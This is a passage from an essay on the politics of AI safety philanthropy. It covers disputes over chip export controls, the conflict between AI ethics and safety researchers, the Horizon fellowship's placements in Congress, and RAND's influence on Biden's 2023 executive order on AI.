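One reply is that Open Philanthropy also funded work on cooperation. Longterm Wiki's *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace — AI Governance Research (2022)* lists $597,717 for a project on international AI governance led by Matt Sheehan, a China specialist. That is a small fraction of CSET's $102 million, but much of CSET's work had nothing to do with chip controls, and other grantees also studied cooperation.

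Defenders of the export controls also argue that a lead in computing power gives the United States time to make AI safe before a rival catches up. ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a retrospective interview, summarizes Buchanan's more modest view that the lead "buys the U.S. time, not safety". American companies could spend that time on safety research or use it to build more powerful systems sooner, so the argument depends on domestic safety policies that the controls don't supply.

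The US-China rivalry began before CSET. China was already subsidizing its chip industry, and Trump's campaign against Huawei had nothing to do with AI safety. But people from CSET helped make chips central to the rivalry, and nobody has shown that the benefits for safety outweighed the damage to relations, which makes this an example of the sign uncertainty that Muehlhauser described.

### The criticism from Nvidia and David Sacks

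Opponents in the technology industry came to suspect that safety advocates were using China to argue for a policy they wanted for other reasons. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast has an obvious reason to want chips to be scarce. Democratic and Republican officials who would reject a slowdown might still accept export controls if they thought the target was the Chinese military.

David Sacks, an investor who served as Trump's White House adviser on AI, has made a related accusation against Anthropic. MRC Free Speech America, a conservative advocacy site, reported that in March 2026 he described a "permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models". Under it, companies would need the government's approval to release a model or to sell AI chips anywhere in the world. He called this regulatory capture, meaning rules that end up serving an interest group, because new companies, unlike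 large ones, couldn't cope with it. Sacks allowed that Anthropic's motive might be ideological.

He had also attacked Anthropic for hiring from Biden's AI team. Chhabra now leads national security policy there and still argues for strong export controls as a way to stop adversaries from using American technology against American troops. So the link from safety funders to CSET, the White House and Anthropic is real, and Anthropic would benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips. But a company that wants to handicap its competitors doesn't necessarily want AI as a whole to slow down.

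Nvidia's public case was mostly about markets. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for keeping Chinese firms reliant on American chips, which is close to what Khan had recommended in 2019. *Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* (2025), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, made the economic argument in more detail. It argued that American firms need global sales to pay for the next generation of products, and that cutting China off encourages it to build its own industry. Nvidia had reported a $5.5 billion loss from restrictions on a chip it had designed to comply with earlier rules. These objections can be right regardless of safety advocates' motives.

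The suspicion about motives fits some controls better than others. Keeping chips from China does little to slow American laboratories and could leave more chips for them. Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (2024) reported that Biden's officials were preparing worldwide caps, which would have reached far beyond China and come closer to the permission system that Sacks dislikes. The suspicion also fits location tracking, which could help a future government find large collections of chips and enforce limits on AI.

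Many supporters of export controls want AI development to speed up. *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, from the conservative think tank American Compass, calls for a ban on all sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China so that the United States can extend its lead. Safety funders helped build the expertise behind the controls, but their funding can't explain this much support on the right.

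### Where the chip dispute stands in December 2026

Nvidia prevailed in the dispute over chip exports in 2025. With White House support, it lobbied successfully to remove the Gain AI Act from the annual defense bill. The act would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips. In December Trump's administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a powerful but older chip, to approved Chinese customers. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, the government would take 25 percent of the revenue, and most Republicans stayed quiet.

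*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how the position changed. In late October, *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials believed a businesswoman close to Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of helping China get restricted chips. Beijing denies that she is a spy. Huang resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after Trump pressed Nvidia's board to take him back.

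Congress now looks likely to tighten the rules. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to put three measures in the defense bill:

- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips comparable to Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries.
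- The Chip Security Act would require a way of tracking exported AI chips.
- The Match Act would press allies to limit China's access to chipmaking tools, the choke point in Khan's 2019 paper.

Both chambers still have to pass the bill, and the president has to sign it. Nvidia has also shifted its position. It has signaled that it could support some limits and will require certain cloud companies abroad to use its tracking software.

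Republicans are divided over chip sales to China, both between Congress and the White House and within the cabinet. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana champions the AI Overwatch Act, and House Speaker Mike Johnson favors limiting China's access. Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks—and testing Trump's truce* reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted tighter controls, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saw merit in Huang's view. Trump allowed the H200 sales but opposes selling China the most advanced chips, and the White House has signaled support for some of the new measures.

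Prominent Democrats are much more united. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts senator and one of the party's leading critics of large companies, works with Banks and backs all three measures. The Democratic leaders in both chambers, Chuck Schumer and Hakeem Jeffries, want Congress to act. Democrats differ mainly in emphasis, with some stressing the military danger and others Nvidia's influence over Trump. Left-wing opposition to the China framing comes more from outside Congress. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act in January, months before the scandal.

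Democrats won both chambers in November's midterm elections and take control in January 2027. Republican leaders therefore have a reason to settle the terms in this year's bill, while Democrats hope to use the issue to portray Trump as weak on national security.

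## The dispute with AI ethics researchers over extinction and present harms

Presenting AI to Washington as a security problem overshadowed concerns about workers and civil rights. AI ethics researchers, who study present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and labor exploitation, similarly thought that warnings of human extinction drew attention to an imagined disaster and away from people whom companies were already hurting.

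Their objection has four steps:

1. Public attention, research money and legislators' time are limited.
2. Talk of extinction takes some of each away from the harms AI already causes.
3. Technology companies, and the donors who got rich from them, gain from this. A company loses little by discussing a hypothetical superintelligence, while rules on training data or working conditions would cost it money now. The warnings also make its product sound powerful.
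4. Anyone who puts extinction first is therefore taking a political side, even if they sincerely believe the issue is neutral.

Critics can hold this view without accusing anyone of lying, since a donor who honestly fears extinction may still shift attention in a way that suits companies. They also don't need to claim that safety advocates favor a political party. They see a conflict between companies and rich people on one side and workers and minorities on the other, so a count of how safety advocates vote wouldn't answer their criticism. An essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, similarly describes the dispute among AI factions as partly a contest over power and resources.

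### The open letters of 2023

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the Puerto Rico conference that impressed Karnofsky, published an open letter. The institute called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 2,000 people signed within days, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. In the letter, which Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reproduces, the signatories asked whether people should automate away all jobs and build nonhuman minds that might one day replace humans, and insisted that unelected tech leaders should not make such decisions.

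The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They argued that a large language model strings words together from patterns in its training text without understanding them, and warned about bias and environmental harm. Mitchell objected to the letter's use of their work. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. She also thought the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about $4.2 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

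The four answered together on 31 March in a statement from DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded. They blamed the letter's focus on longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology, and listed three kinds of harm that it neglected:

- Companies exploit workers and take people's data to build products that enrich a few firms.
- Synthetic media spread quickly, reproduce oppression and make it harder to know what is true.
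- A few people are gaining power, which makes social inequality worse.

The ethics researchers wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to take responsibility for what their systems produce. They agreed with the letter that tech leaders shouldn't decide alone, but didn't want academics who depend on Silicon Valley money to decide either. They wanted a say for the people most affected, such as migrants under automated border surveillance, artists, gig workers and workers traumatized by filtering AI output.

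The two texts had more in common than the argument suggested. Both supported marking synthetic media, and the letter also proposed legal liability for harm from AI. It mentioned propaganda and job losses, so the four were slightly unfair to write that it addressed none of the ongoing harms. But it treated these mostly as questions about the future, and it offered nothing to the workers and artists whose labor had gone into existing systems.

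The Center for AI Safety, an Open Philanthropy grantee, followed on 30 May with a one-sentence statement. It called for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). More than 350 people signed, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton.

The charge of helping the industry fits this statement better than the pause letter. Executives could sign the statement without promising to do anything, and it ranked the dangers of their technology with those of nuclear weapons. A six-month pause would have cost the leading laboratories money, though it might have helped Musk, who had registered a competing company, xAI, the month the letter came out and needed time to catch up.

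### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went on to offer a historical explanation of why Silicon Valley's builders and worriers think alike. Their paper appeared in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that could do most of the intellectual work people do. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven movements:

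- transhumanism, which aims to enhance human beings through technology;
- extropianism, an optimistic and largely libertarian branch of transhumanism;
- singularitarianism, which expects AI to bring a sudden break in history;
- cosmism, which hopes to spread intelligence through the universe;
- rationalism, here the community around Eliezer Yudkowsky;
- effective altruism;
- longtermism.

Gebru and Torres trace the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices are still widespread among people building AGI. In their view, the resulting systems harm marginalized groups and concentrate power, while the builders use the language of safety to avoid accountability.

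Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on this history. Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, explains that an AGI would have no defined set of uses, which is a problem for anyone trying to make it safe. Engineers normally test a product against the jobs it is supposed to do. Gebru and Torres therefore want researchers to build systems for specific tasks, a position surprisingly close to Karnofsky's preference in 2012 for AI that worked as a tool.

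The movements do share roots. Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a prominent British eugenicist. Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky took part in the extropians' mailing list in the 1990s. In 2023, Bostrom apologized for a racist email he had sent to the list.

Inferring shared politics from shared roots is a much bigger step. People can inherit a question from a movement without inheriting its prejudices, so critics need evidence about what AI safety researchers believe and do now. In its online guide to the paper, Globaia cautions that not everyone associated with the seven movements holds all the views it describes, and that many people who work on AI don't know of the connection. Globaia describes the paper's claim as being about the ideologies driving the race to AGI, which is narrower than a claim about the politics of each person in the field.

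The bundle also includes people who want opposite policies. Critics often count the investor Marc Andreessen as part of it, yet he listed "existential risk" and "tech ethics" as enemies of progress in his 2023 manifesto. Gebru and Torres could answer that accelerationists and safety advocates disagree only about how to build AGI, because both want someone to build it eventually. Many safety researchers do want that, including those at Anthropic, but the ones who would ban AGI do not. The history of eugenics also can't show that the bundle leans toward either American party, since early eugenics had both progressive and conservative supporters.

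### How the safety community produces its ideas

In their 2024 *First Monday* paper, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, who began the project at Princeton, studied how the AI safety community works today. An "epistemic culture" is the set of habits by which a group decides what counts as knowledge. The researchers used qualitative methods to trace the origins of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety as ideas, then to analyze how the community develops and spreads them.

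They found four main channels, which Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy center, listed in its announcement of a talk by Ahmed:

| Channel | What it does |
|---|---|
| Web forums and career advice | Recruits people and gives them a common vocabulary |
| Forecasts of AI progress | Turns a distant worry into one with a date |
| Research papers | Gives the community's concerns an academic form |
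| Prize competitions | Pays people to work on questions the community considers important |

Ahmed and her colleagues conclude that the community's moral convictions are hard to separate from its claims to knowledge. Its members have spread through companies, universities and policy groups, so they can keep influencing the debate about AI.

A small number of donors can affect every channel. A student might read an advice site that Open Philanthropy funds, enter the field because of a forecast by its staff, and then submit to an essay contest it pays for. In 2023, Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 for essays on AI risk that might change its own views. This shows some openness to criticism, but it also chose the questions.

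The study does not compare AI safety with other research communities, so it can't show whether the safety community is unusually closed. AI ethics also has its own conferences, funders and shared assumptions. Some of the concern does appear in the field's own press, where Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that researchers who built a separate intellectual world escaped the burdens of academia but may have lost some of its strengths.

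The findings help the ethics researchers' case by describing a route by which donors' priorities can reach officials without any change in public opinion. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser on AI, had a similar worry about donor-funded fellows in Washington. But the study does not measure whether other issues lost attention as a result, or record anyone's political party.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

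Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction claim in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. The participants lived in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a Zurich research program on digitalization. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the experiments, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting the data. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports the results.

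In an experiment, some participants read news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic threat, others read about its immediate effects on society, and others read about its benefits. The researchers measured how much participants worried about different risks. If extinction talk distracts people from present harms, those who read about catastrophe should have become less worried about problems such as bias and misinformation.

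Headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Across the experiments, participants were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. Gilardi concluded in a University of Zurich press release that public discussion should not be "either-or".

This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI. But reading a few headlines is different from following the news for years, and people may say in a survey that they care about two problems but act on only one. The bigger limitation is that the experiments tested members of the public, not institutions, which may have to choose between the two problems. A legislative committee may have time for only one AI hearing in a given month, and a foundation has a fixed budget.

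*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

The evidence about governments is mixed. Britain's AI summit in November 2023 concentrated on the most advanced systems and their possible misuse or loss of control, which gave critics a plausible example of attention to present harms being crowded out. But Biden's executive order on AI, issued two days before the summit, required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results and also included measures on civil rights and workers. The two events don't settle the matter, but the order shows that a government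 can act on both kinds of harm at once.

It is also hard to tell whether Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety has taken resources from AI ethics. If its leaders had never taken extinction seriously, most of the money would probably have gone to its other causes, such as malaria prevention or farm animal welfare, and little to AI ethics. But the grants could still displace ethics work at the institutions that receive them. A university that can win a large grant for safety research may hire a safety researcher instead of someone who studies discrimination.

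*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, challenges the claim that extinction talk serves technology companies. It considers whether such talk caused the boom in AI investment and offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused the boom and rapid progress then made people worry. It also points to agreements at OpenAI that restricted what people could disclose. These seem to have discouraged discussion of all harms, which one would not expect from a company that wanted to use extinction as a diversion. The analysis concedes that executives who promote self-regulation while resisting actual regulation could draw attention away from present harms.

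The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar point about employees in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, from October 2026. He reports that AI companies discourage staff from talking publicly about extinction, and that worried employees keep resigning so that they can speak. Companies that used extinction warnings as advertising would be unlikely to discourage them. Some executives may still have found the subject useful when they controlled the message, as they did with the one-sentence statement of 2023.

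Mowshowitz also quotes polling by David Shor, a Democratic pollster, in which 80 percent of voters thought AI was likely to cause widespread job losses and 64 percent thought it could threaten humanity's survival. Many voters must therefore hold both worries. A single poll can't show whether one fear reduces the other, but these figures fit Hoes and Gilardi's result better than the claim that fear of extinction strongly distracts people from other harms.

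### Replies and attempts at common ground

Safety researchers usually reply that people can work on both problems. In June 2023, *Nature* published an editorial urging readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, asks why we shouldn't care about both, and about the connections between them. It mainly objects that the editorial ignored how risk management works, since a small chance of an enormous loss can deserve attention even when most experts expect it not to happen.

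This reply defends research on extinction, but it doesn't show that the current division of money is right. Someone can accept that both problems matter and still think one gets far too much money. To answer that objection, a funder would have to compare what an extra dollar achieves in each field, which is very hard to estimate for research on extinction.

Other researchers have tried to connect the two subjects. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that today's systems could make other catastrophes more likely, even if nobody builds an AI with goals of its own. For instance, a society that cannot agree on basic facts would probably handle a pandemic or a nuclear crisis badly. If so, some work on present harms also reduces existential risk. The paper doesn't estimate the size of the effect, so funders can't use it to decide how much to spend. It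 also treats present harms as important partly because they affect the risk of extinction, and somebody who has lost a job to a biased algorithm may reasonably want people to care about that for its own sake.

A different approach is to redefine the field. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the view that AI safety includes any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems. Research on bias and privacy would then belong to the field as much as research on loss of control. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that this conflicts with how many safety researchers and organizations talk. A broader definition might make cooperation easier, but the two groups would still have to compete for the same grants.

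Some advocates have a practical reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and campaign groups, argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public action because people find it hard to think about their own deaths or grasp exponential growth. According to their message tests, concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. Groups that sell communication advice have an interest in finding that the old messages failed, and these tests predate the wave of alarm in autumn 2026. If they are right, though, a safety campaign that wants public support will end up discussing many of the subjects that ethics researchers accused it of neglecting.

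### The 2026 argument over whether the left has ignored AI

The ethics researchers had accused safety advocates of ignoring real problems. In early 2026 the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans made a similar charge against much of the left, arguing in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* that it was ignoring AI itself.

He mainly criticized the idea that a language model is merely "autocomplete" because it predicts the next word. He found versions of it in *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *n+1*, and traced it largely to Bender and the stochastic parrots paper. He replied that one can't infer much about what a system can do from a simple description of its mechanism. A model may have to build some representation of the world to predict words well across an enormous range of text. Developers also now train models to reason through problems step by step. He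 compared the "autocomplete" argument to the old claim that carbon dioxide can't warm the planet because it makes up only 0.04 percent of the atmosphere.

Kagan-Kans thought this belief led the left into contradictions. If AI barely works, the huge investment in it needs another explanation, so writers call it a con. They warn that managers will replace workers with machines, but they also insist that the machines can't do the work. People who expect the bubble to burst have little reason to plan for AI's effects on employment or democracy.

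He offered a less ideological explanation for the split. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, told him that those most optimistic about rapid progress had disproportionately moved to industry, partly because it has the computing power. The academics who stayed were more skeptical, and people on the left tend to trust academics. Similarly, Ahmed and her colleagues found that safety researchers had built their own forums and institutions, so each group has had fewer chances to hear the other's best arguments.

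Brian Merchant, a technology journalist and critic of the industry, replied in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He pointed out that polls show more Americans concerned than enthusiastic about AI, and that local coalitions have often stopped data centers. The public also cheered the actors and screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 partly to keep studios from using AI against them. Merchant credited much of this to arguments from unions, environmental groups and left-wing artists. He suspected that people who called the left ignorant wanted to change the terms of the debate, and described Transformer as an effective altruist newsletter.

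Coefficient Giving's funding of Transformer is a good reason to consider the outlet's interests, but the magazine quotations are still evidence. A better criticism is that Kagan-Kans hand-picked his examples and did not measure how common the autocomplete view is. He also conceded that left-of-center politicians were doing better than intellectuals, and named Bernie Sanders and New York assemblymember Alex Bores as taking AI seriously.

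The two writers largely examined different things. Kagan-Kans looked at what left-wing magazines, academics and social media users believe about AI, while Merchant looked at laws, strikes and public opinion. The left can be wrong about what AI can do and still win fights over who controls it. *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (2026) makes clear that Merchant doesn't deny the technology is sophisticated, though he still rejects the extinction claim.

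The argument reached Italy, where Il Foglio covered it in *Il complicato rapporto tra l'intelligenza artificiale e la sinistra* (2026). The newspaper saw some value in the left's skepticism but warned that if the left stood aside, it would leave AI law to the Trumpist right. Singal, in *AI Is Too Consequential For Half-Baked Lefty Critiques*, sided with Kagan-Kans, mostly because of his own experience with AI as an editor. A writer at the games and culture site Aftermath sided with Merchant and objected that businesses were forcing an unpopular technology on their workers and customers.

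Catherine Bracy, whose group TechEquity leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning organizations in California, mostly sided with the critics. She argued in *The Critics are Right* that progressives need a political program for AI whether or not AGI is close. She accepted Merchant's evidence that the left was gaining ground but credited much of this to the industry's bad behavior. She complained that AI safety groups had more money than hers and seemed to save their harshest criticism for the left.

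Bracy had recently attended a conference of the Future of Life Institute, whose letter had angered the stochastic parrots researchers three years earlier. The guests included religious leaders, right-leaning influencers and parents who blamed chatbots for harming their children. They wrote a "Pro-Human AI Declaration" that combined limits on corporate power with protection of the family. Safety advocates and left-wing campaigners could both support it, but agreeing on specific laws has been harder. In late March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on AI data centers, and Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reported that the populist turn was not going quite as traditional safety advocates had hoped.

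## Funded fellows and advisers in Washington, 2022–2024

If legislators have time for only a few AI problems, as the ethics researchers feared, their advisers matter a great deal. Few congressional offices had staff who understood AI, and Open Philanthropy's money supported fellows in Congress and federal agencies. It also paid for research at RAND, a think tank that helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI.

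### How the Horizon fellowship works

The fellowship began inside Open Philanthropy, which in 2021 invited people with knowledge of AI or biotechnology to train for a full-time post in a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank. It expected most of them to have no policy experience and listed "drafting legislation" among the duties of a congressional fellow.

Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist who had helped launch CSET, the Georgetown think tank, ran the program. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalled that CSET often found it easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI than to take a chance on engineers who knew nothing about policy. He had no charity of his own, so Open Philanthropy hosted the program until he set up the Horizon Institute for Public Service in 2022.

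Horizon selects the fellows and gives them about ten weeks of part-time training in how policymaking works. Fellows then talk to possible hosts, and a placement goes ahead only if both sides want it. The fellow and host agree on a term of one or two years, which Horizon funds. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year plus a health-insurance stipend, and recent graduates earned $70,000. Zwetsloot kept salaries near government levels because he wanted people who would stay in public service. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal Government* (2026) describes a new senior level for people with 12 or more years of experience, some of whom will advise senior decision-makers.

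The first group, in 2022, cost $2,869,940. Open Philanthropy published the names, hosts and biographies of the 15 fellows. Ten went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to the Senate. The biographies show that ten worked on AI and five on biosecurity. At least three had been at institutes that study extinction or other long-term risks. But one had researched algorithmic fairness and joined a project on equity in government technology, another had organized for the civil rights group Data for Black Lives, and a third came from Nvidia.

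Open Philanthropy's role in selecting fellows is less clear. Its spokesperson, Mike Levine, said it played no active role in screening, training or placing them, and Zwetsloot said he had run the project independently. Yet the 2021 call went out in Open Philanthropy's name, and extending a fellowship required its agreement. These accounts are compatible if Zwetsloot made the decisions as a consultant, but the program legally belonged to Open Philanthropy for the first group of fellows.

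Open Philanthropy's share of Horizon's later funding is also hard to determine. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million of this, or 39 percent. Another $14 million came through donor-advised funds at the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and the filings don't identify the donors. Open Philanthropy may also have recommended some of those grants, so its share could be well above 39 percent. Horizon's policy is to refuse money from anyone who wants to use the fellowship to obtain a specific policy.

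### The rules for staff paid from outside

News reports usually cite the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the law that lets Horizon pay people who work in government. The act mainly concerns executive agencies, which may borrow staff from universities and qualifying nonprofits under a written agreement. Federal conflict-of-interest law bars the borrowed staff from taking part in official matters that could affect their own finances or those of their regular employer.

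House ethics guidance allows fellows from established educational programs but warns offices against assigning them duties that would benefit the sponsor. The Senate requires outsiders who work there full time for more than 90 days a year to agree in writing to follow its code of conduct.

These rules deal mostly with money and direct benefits to a sponsor, so they don't fit a donor interested in the policy itself. A Horizon fellow who helped write an AI safety bill would probably earn nothing from it, and neither would Horizon, but the bill might be what Horizon's largest known funder wanted.

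Such arrangements were common before Horizon existed, and congressional offices wanted free expert help, whoever paid for it. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress for decades, and in 2019 about 100 offices competed for 30 of its fellows. TechCongress' *June 2023 Congressional Innovation Fellows* lists past technology fellows in the offices of both Rand Paul, a libertarian Republican, and Mark Takano, a progressive Democrat.

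### Politico's investigation

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Its central evidence was a list of Horizon fellows in offices likely to write AI law. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had chosen three senators to help him on AI legislation, and all three had a fellow.

| Host | Party in charge | What was known about the fellow |
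|---|---|---|
| Senator Martin Heinrich | Democratic | Worked on AI; attended Schumer's closed forum on AI |
| Senator Mike Rounds | Republican | Worked on AI; attended the same forum |
| Senator Todd Young | Republican | Worked on biosecurity, with limited involvement in AI, according to his office |
| Senator Richard Blumenthal | Democratic | Had come directly from OpenAI |
| House Science Committee | Republican | Worked on AI under the committee's policy staff |
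| Senate Commerce Committee | Democratic | Worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act; later hired full-time |

The placements had split evenly between the parties, but by autumn 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Horizon had also sent fellows to the Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank.

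The critics Politico quoted worried more about the subject of the advice than about its party. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had co-written the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction". He thought Congress might make only one serious attempt at AI legislation before losing interest, and feared the network would direct it at the wrong problem. He also complained that lawmakers could not see the conflicts of interest behind the advice.

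Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, objected to a proposal by Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley to require a government license to build advanced AI. She expected only a few large companies to be able to comply, which would protect OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had ties to Open Philanthropy and its donors. Levine replied that rules aimed at the most powerful models would burden those rich companies and leave smaller ones alone. Both could be right, because a license for the largest models would not hinder a small company until it tried to catch up with the leaders. OpenAI's Sam Altman had urged Congress to require licenses, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed them because they looked "like picking winners".

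Two critics focused on ethics. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, wanted to stop fellows from working on any issue in which their funder had a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. He compared Horizon to a hypothetical foundation that the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC would use to pay for foreign policy staff.

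Stretton's rule would be hard to apply, because people who fund fellowships usually care about the subject. Under it, a medical charity could not pay for a health fellow. Skaggs' proposal is more practical. Open Philanthropy and Horizon had already published the fellows' names and hosts, but a senator's visitors would have had little reason to know who was paying the aide they met.

Zwetsloot answered that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies, direct fellows to particular offices or screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk. Politico countered with an August 2022 Open Philanthropy document, which said the program would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said candidates need not hold any particular worldview. The document does not strictly contradict Zwetsloot's answer, since being interested in a risk is different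 from believing that it is large. But a program that advertises for people interested in catastrophes will probably attract more people who fear them than a general technology fellowship would.

Effective altruists who discussed the article online were divided. Several thought Politico had held the movement's critics to a lower standard than its defenders, and one pointed out that the community had written at length about the questions Venkatasubramanian accused it of skipping. Others were more sympathetic to the article. One thought it was fair to criticize the investments, board seats and marriage that connected Open Philanthropy to AI companies, though he guessed that Horizon would look fairly ordinary compared with other industries' and foundations' dealings with Congress. Another criticized the community for writing mainly for itself, in jargon that assumed readers already accepted its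 premises, and argued that complaining about journalists would achieve little until it explained itself better to outsiders.

The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, soon retold Politico's article as a story about a "left-wing" philanthropy and added that Moskovitz and Tuna had given overwhelmingly to Democrats. The donations show the donors' politics, but two of the four senators on Politico's list were Republicans, and the main critics in the article had attacked the network from the left.

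### RAND and Biden's executive order

In 2022 Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, took charge of RAND, which had advised the American government for about 75 years. The following spring Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity, and Matheny could decide how to spend both grants. In September 2023 he became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission. RAND described him as a trustee with no financial interest.

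In the month of the first grant, Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked with Matheny in the Biden White House, emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several people at the Omidyar Network, the policy network of eBay's founder. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet and told them it was not a RAND report. RAND's spokesperson said that the plan was unfinished and that strict guidelines prevented any funder from influencing its analysis.

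Biden signed his executive order on 30 October 2023. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a later Politico feature, credits RAND with a "crucial role" in drafting it. The best evidence is what Matheny told an internal meeting shortly before the signing. According to the Washington Examiner, he said RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action". That December, Politico reported that RAND had promoted the order's reporting requirements. It cited a recording of the meeting and an unnamed researcher who knew about the drafting.

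The order required companies to tell the government when they trained, or planned to train, a very powerful model. They had to describe how they protected the model from theft and share the results of safety tests. It identified these models by the amount of computation used in training:

- 10^26 arithmetic operations for most models.
- 10^23 operations, a thousand times fewer, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA.
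- For computing clusters, which companies had to report separately, a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second.

A cluster at the third threshold would need a million seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10^26 operations if it ran constantly at full speed. Real training is less efficient and would take longer. Experts generally believed that no existing model had crossed the main threshold, so the rule was aimed at the next generation. Computation is a convenient trigger because it is easy to measure before a model exists, but it is only a rough guide to danger, since a company can often make a smaller model more capable with better data or methods.

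Under the order, the government used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to demand information about companies' plans. A company that reported its plans could go ahead without a license or other approval. The part of the order most closely linked to RAND was therefore much milder than the policy Alstott had circulated in April and Matheny had recommended to Congress.

Within weeks, in December, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that was setting up an AI safety institute under Biden's plans. NIST intended to pay for outside research, and RAND was among the likely recipients. The lawmakers complained that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and had not benefited enough from outside criticism, and they asked how NIST would choose whom to fund.

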